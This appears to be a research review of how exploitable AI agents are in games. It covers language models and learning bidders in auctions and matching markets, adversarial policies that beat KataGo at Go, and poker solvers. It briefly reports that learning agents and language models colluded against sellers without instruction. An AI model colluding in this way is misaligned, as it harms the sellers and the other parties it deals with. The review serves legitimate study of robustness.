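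Both agents also need the same baseline. The language model needs to be tested with several prompts, with the worst result reported as well as the average. The study also has to state which tools the agent may use. A random-number generator alone reduced Haiku's loss of ground from 26 percent to nothing measurable. An agent that can run code could solve a small game with CFR, and the test would then measure that algorithm rather than the model's own play.

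Leduc hold'em is small enough for a test that meets these conditions. A tester could clear a language model's memory between hands and sample it 100 times in each of the game's 936 situations, which would take 93,600 queries per prompt. The tester could then use half of the replies to compute a best response and the other half to score it. The same procedure would work on an A2C agent. Without a common test like this, Foster's percentages and Timbers and colleagues' 4.78 can't be compared on one scale, because they come from different games with different units and attackers.

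## Do learned agents play the truthful strategy when the rules make it the best one?

In most strategic games, an odd-looking move can be a sensible reply to what the player expects its opponent to do. Under strategy-proof rules, no strategy does better than truthful play, whatever the opponents do, so an agent meant to maximise its profit in a second-price auction makes a mistake if it bids anything but its true value.

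Other people can profit when an agent doesn't bid its true value. Suppose an object is worth 10 to the agent and 9 to a truthful rival. If the agent bids 7, the rival wins at a price of 7 and gains 2. If the agent had bid 10, it would have won at a price of 9 and gained 1. If the agent habitually bids 12, a seller who knows this can set a minimum price of 12 and collect 2 more than the object is worth to the agent.

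Compared with bidding truthfully, the agent can lose at most the gap between its bid and its value. The average gap, which many auction experiments report, is therefore the average loss that an opponent who knew every bid in advance could cause. Ordinary opponents cause much smaller losses. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $49, a bidder with a value of $25 who bids $22 against two truthful rivals loses less than 10 cents an auction on average, although it could lose as much as $3.

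### Language models in sealed-bid auctions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models in auctions that economists had already run with people. Each auction had three bidders, all played by the same model. Each bidder received a private value between 0 and 49 and an instruction to maximise its expected profit, and none saw the results of earlier auctions.

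The table shows the average gap between the bids and a benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The benchmark is the bidder's true value in second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy, it is the equilibrium bid, two-thirds of that value. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published averages, so those figures are approximate.

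| Bidder | Second-price gap (number of bids) | First-price gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% (87) | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% (87) | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% (270) | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% (90) | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% (90) | 38.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, was almost perfect in both formats. The three other large models, like people, did much better when the rules were strategy-proof, but their errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In the human experiment used for comparison, about 92 percent of the untruthful second-price bids were too high, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too low.

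*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that two models bid very differently in the same strategy-proof auction. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 runs, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The right bidder still won every time, so the difference would not have shown up in the outcomes alone. An earlier version of the experiment understated Scout's truthfulness because the software read the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last.

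Zhu, Shah and Parkes (*Engineering Simplicity*, 2026) looked for the source of such errors in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. They tested Gemma 3 27B and the three large non-reasoning models from the table. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it, so the mistake was usually in the plan. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

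GPT-4o stated this intention at similar rates under all three sets of rules: in 66 percent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 percent for second-price auctions, and 60 percent for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In a third-price auction with three bidders, the equilibrium is to bid twice one's value, but GPT-4o's bids averaged 88 percent of its value.

### How the prompt changes the bid

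Zhu and colleagues also added advice to the second-price auction instructions. The table shows the average gap between bid and value, pooled over the four models.

| Addition or change to the prompt | Gap without it | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins or loses, and says that the bid does not set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Says that the bid decides whether you win and not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
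| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining the rule to the model helped, but encouraging it to think about its opponents hurt. That fits the theory, since a truthful bidder can ignore its opponents' plans. The two improvements are statistically significant on their own, but narrowly lose significance after correction for all 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

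Four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) bid almost truthfully under the ordinary description of the auction, with an average gap of 3 cents between bid and value. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the payment rule without changing it, telling bidders that their "price to win" would be the highest bid placed by any other player. The two GPT models still bid truthfully, but Sonnet 5's average gap rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini's from $0.12 to $2.24. Sonnet 5 had often correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, but mistakenly applied it to this second-price auction.

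A rival could easily exploit this. If the object is worth $30 to the model, the model bids $20 under the first-price formula, and a rival who values the object at $24 wins it for $20. All four models are older than those in Foster's matching-pennies experiment, so current models may not make the same mistake. Still, near-perfect bids under one description of an auction are weak evidence that a model will recognise the same auction under another description.

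### Matching students to schools

Strategy-proof rules also exist for markets without prices. In deferred acceptance, for example, each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its preferred applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no one is rejected. A student loses nothing by listing a popular school first, because a rejection never harms their chances at the next school.

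In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. They ran 100 trials of each combination of model, rules, preferences and setting. In the markets that allow a comparison with people, the models submitted their true rankings under deferred acceptance 95 percent of the time, while people did so about 55 percent of the time. When applicants chose in a random order, the models were truthful in at least 99 percent of cases.

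The models were less truthful under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. The complexity of the rules may explain this, but the experiment could not determine whether the models misunderstood the rules or strategised too much.

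Hoshino and colleagues also tested the Boston mechanism, where acceptances are final in each round, so a student rejected by one school may find the next already full. Students can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. The models often misreported, and those that did usually got a place they preferred, leaving others worse off. Strategy-proof rules prevent honest agents from losing out to more calculating ones in this way.

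In Zhu and colleagues' version of deferred acceptance, the four older models ranked 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only redirects an application reduced the error rate to 0.2 percent, while asking them to plan for the first rejection raised it to 7.8 percent.

### Rules that make the truth obvious

People also misreport under strategy-proof rules. To help them, Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that at any point where a player might depart from the truthful strategy, the worst outcome from sticking to it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing.

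A sealed-bid second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof. If the object is worth 10, the worst outcome of bidding 10 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best outcome of bidding 7 is to win at a price near zero and gain almost 10. The bidder can see that 10 is the better bid only by comparing the two bids separately for each thing the rivals might do. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021) describes obvious strategy-proofness as a way to spare people this case-by-case reasoning.

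An ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof. The price rises on a clock, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. At a price of 6, leaving brings 0, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 can't bring less. Once the price passes 10, leaving still brings 0, and staying can't bring more.

Language models, like people, bid closer to their value with the clock. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's average bid rose from $5.30 below its value to $0.30 below, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 below to $0.50 below. The clock did not show when rivals left, so the models had no extra information. Claude 3.5 Haiku left close to its value whether or not its plan stated the correct rule, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from the format. The evidence is limited because a clock auction stops when only one bidder remains, so we can't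 see how far above its value the winner might have gone.

In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-4o's gap fell from 10.7 percent to under 1 percent, but GPT-5-mini produced no usable bids. It stated the dominant strategy but failed to go through the auction step by step. Wording still affected clock auction results in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out at a price that was on average $0.49 from its value under one description of how bidders' values arise and $2.12 under another.

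Some strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) shows this for stable matching in general, although deferred acceptance does have such a version for some special patterns of school priorities.

### Bidders that learn by trial and error

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The bidder keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each auction, it adjusts the estimate for the bid it made.

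In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning bidders compete a million times for an object worth 1 to each, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Bids could range from 0.05 to 0.95, and in a single first-price or second-price auction, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. In second-price auctions, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, they learned to bid low together, and the seller's average revenue was 0.24.

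The difference arises after one bidder outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.3 until one tries 0.5 and starts winning every time. In a first-price auction, that bidder gradually learns that 0.35 would also win and cost less, so the two bids tend to converge again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so it has no incentive to lower its bid.

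Banchio and Skrzypacz found that the dominant strategy does not explain why bidders always reached 0.95 in second-price auctions. They ran auctions in which the price was a weighted average of the two bids. Only the pure second-price version has a dominant strategy, but the bidders also always reached 0.95 when the price was close to the losing bid. They also found that first-price bids rose to near the competitive level if the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won, because the bidders could then update their estimates for every bid at once.

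The contrast between first-price and second-price auctions doesn't hold in every setting. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features of the auction and the algorithm together. For Q-learning bidders with constant values, the format had a negligible effect on revenue, and the number of bidders had the largest effect. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with a different family of learning algorithms, and first-price auctions raised more when bidders had to spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as advertisers do.

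Learning bidders may also never become truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied multiplicative weights, an algorithm that shifts probability towards bids that would have done well in the past. In a second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder soon bids above 0.5 every time. The weaker bidder then loses with every bid up to its value, so all those bids do equally well. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and the average price is about 0.27, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding. This reduces the seller's revenue but not the weaker bidder's payoff.

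Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* why other studies found that such algorithms do learn to be truthful. If values change every round, each bidder wins sometimes and gets useful feedback. If values are fixed, the weaker bidder becomes truthful in second-price auctions only when it learns strictly faster than the stronger one. The researchers propose adding some randomness to who wins, so that even a low bidder's choice affects its payoff. The seller can run such an auction first and switch to an ordinary one once the bidders have learned.

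Language models can skip this practice because they read the rules. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared a language-model bidder with a simple trial-and-error learner in repeated auctions where households trade electricity. The language model traded more in the early rounds, while the learner was still trying out prices. When the environment changed, the learner's results dropped significantly and the language model's held up better. These trading results do not measure how much a hostile trader could take from either agent.

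### What the rules leave unprotected

A one-line program that bids its owner's value would have a gap of zero in a second-price auction. Strategy-proof rules can therefore make even a very weak agent impossible to outwit in a single auction, if it follows the rules correctly and knows the right value.

An agent that bids honestly can still lose money if it has the wrong value for the object. If a seller convinces it that an object worth 10 is worth 15, a bid of 15 can lose up to 5. A Q-learning bidder that receives the object's real worth as its reward would eventually learn from such losses, but a language-model agent that relies on the seller's description might not. In these auction experiments, the researchers supplied the values, so the results provide little evidence about this risk.

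People can also gain by giving their own agents false values. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two users whose multiplicative-weights agents bid for them in repeated second-price auctions. The first user values the object at 0.4 and the second at 0.5. If both tell their agents the truth, the first user's agent always loses in the long run. If the first user instead claims a value of 1, that agent always wins, at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 an auction. The second user's profit falls from more than 0.1 an auction to nothing. So rules that are strategy-proof for bidders may not be strategy-proof for the people who instruct learning bidders. In first-price auctions, by contrast, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best by telling their agents the truth.

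The rules also don't stop bidders from cooperating against the seller. If two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 1 and 0.5, the first saves 0.5 when the second bids nothing, so it can afford to pay the second to do so. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that this kind of collusion emerges when learning agents can pay one another, and that it may leave the seller with no revenue. Economists have a stronger standard for groups that misreport together, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that it does not capture collusion that arises from learning without communication. Q-learning algorithms have reached prices above the competitive level in this way, as have language models that were not told to collude.

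## How exploitable are agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Under strategy-proof auction rules, nobody can exploit a bidder that reports its true value, even if the bidder is weak. Go and poker have no such rules, so how exploitable an agent is depends on its own policy. Even Go programs that play far better than any human can be exploited. Researchers have trained opponents that beat one such program almost every time, even though those opponents lose to amateurs. Equilibrium solvers have been much harder to exploit in one form of poker, but surprisingly easy to exploit in another.

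### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

In an early demonstration of exploitability in 2020, Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that had learned through self-play to control humanoid bodies in two-player simulated sports. They trained opponents that could often win simply by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. However, the victims were less skilled than humans, so they might have been exploitable only because they played poorly.

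Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which follows one line of play down the tree and adds a new position to it. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

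The attackers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network against it, an adversary that started from random play. They could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary used the results to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as it began to win.

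The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9 percent of games. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's computing on one graphics processor), or 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the stray stones stopped its large area from counting. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so these wins are weak evidence about KataGo's grasp of ordinary Go.

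Timbers and colleagues attacked an AlphaZero-style Go agent that also lost through end-of-game scoring, so the same caution applies. Their learned opponent won 90 percent of games when the agent played without search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the agent with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional. Timbers and colleagues' method failed against their better-trained chess agents.

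### The ring attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version, so they trained another, which exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the safety of its own stones.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would see, but it fails to detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

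This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which used 4,096 search visits per move and could pass as usual. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each player takes each colour in half the games, the value of the game averages 0.5. KataGo's exploitability at this level of search is therefore at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

More search helps KataGo resist the attack, but slowly. The adversary won 82 percent of games when KataGo used a million visits a move, and 72 percent at 10 million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on a good home computer.

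The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they put players in a single order from weak to strong. The cycle is also evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo, because a program that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too.

The trained adversary did not transfer well to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search predicted the replies KataGo would make, but these programs played different ones. People used the adversary's strategy much more successfully. A Go expert on the research team studied its games, then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The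 expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

So more than one network has this weakness, and an attacker can practise on a public program and then beat a private one without having had access to it.

### What would count as a robust agent?

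KataGo's developers hadn't designed it to resist attacks, so a deliberate effort might fix the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They also proposed three definitions of robustness to judge the defences by, because any Go agent will lose to some opponent, if only to a much stronger one.

An agent is *human-robust* if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. More precisely, the test involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand control to an ordinarily skilled human at any point in a game. The agent fails if that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the agent. KataGo fails because an amateur could take over and save the ring of stones.

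*Training-compute robustness* is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against an agent. For a win rate of one half, it should never exceed the compute used to train the agent, because repeating that training would produce an equally good player. An attack is informative when it needs far less compute than that. As with exploitability, researchers can only bound this number from one side, since an undiscovered attack may need even less compute.

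*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly an agent overcomes an adversary's attack as its search increases. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the agent improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the agent has a flaw that search does little to correct.

### Three attempts to fix the flaw

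The table gives results for the defended players, with the original attack for comparison. The last column is the computing power spent on training the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the victim's. (The original attack cost 14 percent by the first team's estimate and 10 percent by the second's.)

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
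|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on hand-made positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on hand-made positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
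| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from the same process | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision-transformer player | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from hand-made positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained it further against a defended version, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent using a slight variant of the original attack. Such win rates fall when the victim searches more, as the table shows.

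Another attack, called the "gift attack", does not use a ring of stones. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a spot where the rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

Training against one fixed attack left KataGo vulnerable to the next one, so Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18 percent of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The final defender nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost 42 percent of games to the last adversary, which it had not trained against, even when the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

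The harder test was an adversary that had seen none of the intermediate defenders. It took less than 5 percent as much compute to train as the defender, but won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits that are enough for superhuman play. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, so the defence gave partial protection. The defence may also have reduced playing strength, since the original undefended KataGo won 66 percent of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

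Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small patches. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a player based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. By their estimate, it reached top-human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

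A ring attack beat the vision-transformer player too, winning 78 percent of games. The attack took a lot of compute relative to its victim. Most of the 467 percent in the table is compute used to train the original KataGo adversary, but adapting that adversary took about another 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the vision-transformer player. The results are stronger evidence against the developer's explanation than evidence that such players are easy to exploit. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a vision transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

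### Why self-play leaves gaps

With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. Although idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, KataGo has trained against opponents that misjudge the same positions it does. If neither player recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and KataGo won't lose the games that would correct its mistake. This remains a hypothesis, since nobody has trained a comparable player in another way and shown that the flaw disappears.

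Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Training against enough attacks might eventually protect agents from the whole family, but the defenders kept failing on variations that people find no harder than the originals.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that reduces the computation needed for the search. MADRID looks for game situations in which an agent does badly, and it doesn't need to train an opponent to find them. It works with any kind of agent. Developers could use these situations to build a defence, although KataGo's training on hand-made positions suggests that an agent may learn the examples without generalising from them.

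Other defenses include training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the agent keep learning while it is under attack. Every attack described here assumed that the victim's policy was fixed. An agent that keeps learning would be harder to exploit, but its opponent could also influence what it learns.

### What a poker solver guarantees

Counterfactual regret minimisation adds up the regret for each action at every decision, rather than relying on chance to encounter every dangerous opponent. Its next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals at one decision are +3 for raising, +1 for calling and −2 for folding, the next policy raises three-quarters of the time, calls a quarter of the time and never folds.

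Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a player can reduce their regret for the whole game by reducing it separately at each decision. The regret at each decision is weighted by the probability that the situation would arise if the player tried to reach it. The player's regret for the whole game is then no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decisions.

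The link to exploitability takes only a few steps. Player 1's average regret is what its best fixed policy would have earned against player 2's average policy, minus what player 1 actually earned on average. Player 2's regret has the same form. In a zero-sum game their actual earnings cancel, so

R₁ + R₂ = max u₁(σ₁, π̄₂) + max u₂(π̄₁, σ₂),

where π̄₁ and π̄₂ are the two average policies and each maximum is over all the policies that the player could use. The right-hand side is what a best responder would win from each average policy, which is NashConv. If both regrets fall below ε, NashConv falls below 2ε and the average loss per seat to a worst-case opponent falls below ε.

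Zinkevich and colleagues also bound how fast this happens. After T passes, a player's average regret is at most

Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs, N is the number of situations in which it may have to act, and A is the largest number of actions available in any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many passes.

KataGo has no guarantee comparable to the theorem's, which holds only for two-player, zero-sum games in which each player remembers everything it has seen and done. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not the latest one. It also covers only the game that the algorithm actually solved, and this condition caused the most trouble in practice.

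### How close poker programs have come

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, came very close to an unexploitable strategy for two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Their program, Cepheus, ran CFR+, the faster variant of CFR, on 200 machines for 68.5 days. They calculated the exploitability of Cepheus exactly, rather than relying on the theorem, and got 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

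Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands of heads-up limit Texas hold'em an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always making the best response. Luck causes a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds a hand, so after about 61 million hands, the player's average result has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. With a true advantage of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, the player would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

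Cepheus also gave them a way to examine earlier programs. All figures in the table are thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

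The poker program Hyperborean did better against Cepheus every year, but its 2009 version was far more exploitable than the previous one. Its designers had split the game into pieces and solved them separately, which let them represent the cards in more detail but broke the theoretical guarantee.

All the Hyperborean versions in the table used CFR, but they solved a simplified version of the game, which explains their large losses despite the theorem. In the original CFR work, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped hands of similar strength, which reduced 3.19 × 10^14 decision points to about 57 million. Their policy could lose only 2.2 thousandths a hand to an opponent confined to that simplified game. A real opponent can distinguish between hands that the program treats as identical and take advantage of the difference.

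The problem was much worse in no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling used local best response to win more than 3 big blinds a hand from leading programs, mostly because those programs grouped cards together. Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, local best response won 4.8 big blinds a hand using only the bet sizes that the program had planned for, and about the same when it could choose from 56 sizes, so unexpected bets did not explain its losses. Even when local best response could only call or fold, it won between 0.4 and 1.0 big blinds a hand from the four competition programs.

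Those programs date from 2013 to 2016, so the results are weak evidence about later ones. But they show that a program that uses an equilibrium algorithm can still be exploitable.

CFR would be impractical for Go because it has to store regrets for each decision, and Go has around 10^172 possible positions. Cepheus needed about 11 terabytes of storage for a far smaller game. Both KataGo teams point to DeepNash as an alternative. DeepNash is a reinforcement-learning agent for the board game Stratego, and its training method aims for an equilibrium without listing every decision.

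### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

An equilibrium player is safe, but it wins less than it could against a weak opponent. The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier loses nothing to an equal mix and 0.3 a round to constant paper. Suppose an agent plays paper with probability p and the equal mix otherwise. It wins 0.3p a round from this player, but someone who always plays scissors wins p a round from the agent. The agent gains on average only if it is more than 77 percent sure that it faces the first opponent and not the second.

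Playing safely can give up less profit than this suggests. Cepheus did not adapt to the people who played it online, yet it won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the top fifth of those who had played at least 500 hands. Professionals often aim for 50 thousandths against weaker players. In Leduc, however, an equilibrium policy barely profits even from a player who raises wildly, and two recent agents are designed to do better there.

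StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium policy. It then learns to depart from equilibrium, by training towards a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to its current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play is

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − e/0.40),

where e is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds a hand. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.2, the weight is 0.175. At 0.4 or above it is zero, and the agent trains purely on the best response. In actual play, nobody tells the agent how exploitable its opponent is, so it has to judge from how often the opponent has folded, called and raised.

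Across 12 unfamiliar opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium policy did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from playing the wildest opponent, and the average without that opponent is 0.041. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 big blinds a hand worse than the equilibrium policy, perhaps because it bluffed against a player who rarely folded. A version trained only on best responses, without the separate learning phases, had a similar average gain but lost about twice as much to an equilibrium opponent.

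*AlphaExploitem* trains its agent entirely by reinforcement learning. The agent practises against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of its older versions, and hand-written weak players. It also reads a record of all previous hands against its current opponent. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the weak players it had trained with, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid the record. Against new opponents, the figures were 1.16 and 0.52, so the agent had learned to recognise habits and not just particular players.

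Both studies test safety by playing the agent against an equilibrium policy. StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds a hand worse than equilibrium play on the same deals, and AlphaExploitem's agent came close to breaking even. These results are reassuring, but playing against an equilibrium opponent can fail to reveal most of an agent's weakness. Neither study's main experiments include an opponent trained against the finished agent, so the exploitability of both agents is unknown.

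Exploitability would be harder to measure than usual, even in a game as small as Leduc, because both agents remember earlier hands. A worst-case opponent might raise wildly until the agent adjusts, then switch to whatever beats the adjusted policy. The most similar opponent in the AlphaExploitem tests plays an even simpler three-card game and alternates between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent has learned.

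## How do language models fare in poker and other zero-sum games?

Language models lose to good poker solvers, though the best models now lose much less per hand. GPT-4 lost about 1.4 big blinds a hand to one leading solver, and GPT-5.3 lost about 0.16. Nearly all the evidence comes from matches like these, which can fail to reveal most of a player's weaknesses. In the main poker studies, nobody trained an opponent to beat a particular language model, the kind of test that revealed KataGo's weaknesses.

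### Matches in small poker games

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em against four opponents. Three were reinforcement-learning agents: NFSP and DMC, which learn card games through self-play, and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. The fourth was a solver. In Leduc hold'em it was CFR+, and in limit hold'em it was DeepCFR, which approximates CFR with a neural network. Each pair played 50 games, then 50 more with the same random seeds and the seats swapped. The table gives each model's net winnings in chips, where a big blind is 2 chips.

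| Model | NFSP (Leduc) | DQN (Leduc) | DMC (Leduc) | CFR+ (Leduc) | DeepCFR (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −143.5 | −161 | −124 | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93 | −73 | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −18 | −25 | −57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −72 | −75 | −75 | −54 | −73.5 |
| Llama3-8B | −77.5 | −108.5 | −90 | −71 | −206.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 | −205 |
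| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 | −117 |

In Leduc, the larger models held their own against two of the reinforcement-learning agents, while the smallest lost more than 110 chips to everyone. Limit hold'em went worse. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 150 chips in 100 games, and four of the eight models lost more than that to DeepCFR. (The paper's discussion credits GPT-4o with GPT-4.1-mini's Leduc results, so the figures here follow its table.)

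A hundred games is very few for poker. If a typical game of Leduc moves 3 chips one way or the other, luck alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 30 chips, so GPT-4o's loss of 8 to CFR+ could easily have been a win. In limit hold'em, where luck has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds a hand, the total's standard deviation is about 100 chips, close to the 111 that o4-mini won from DQN and the 105 it lost to NFSP. Swapping the seats removes some of this luck, but probably not enough to make single results reliable. The pattern across models is more convincing than any one total, since all eight lost to the solver and to DMC in both games.

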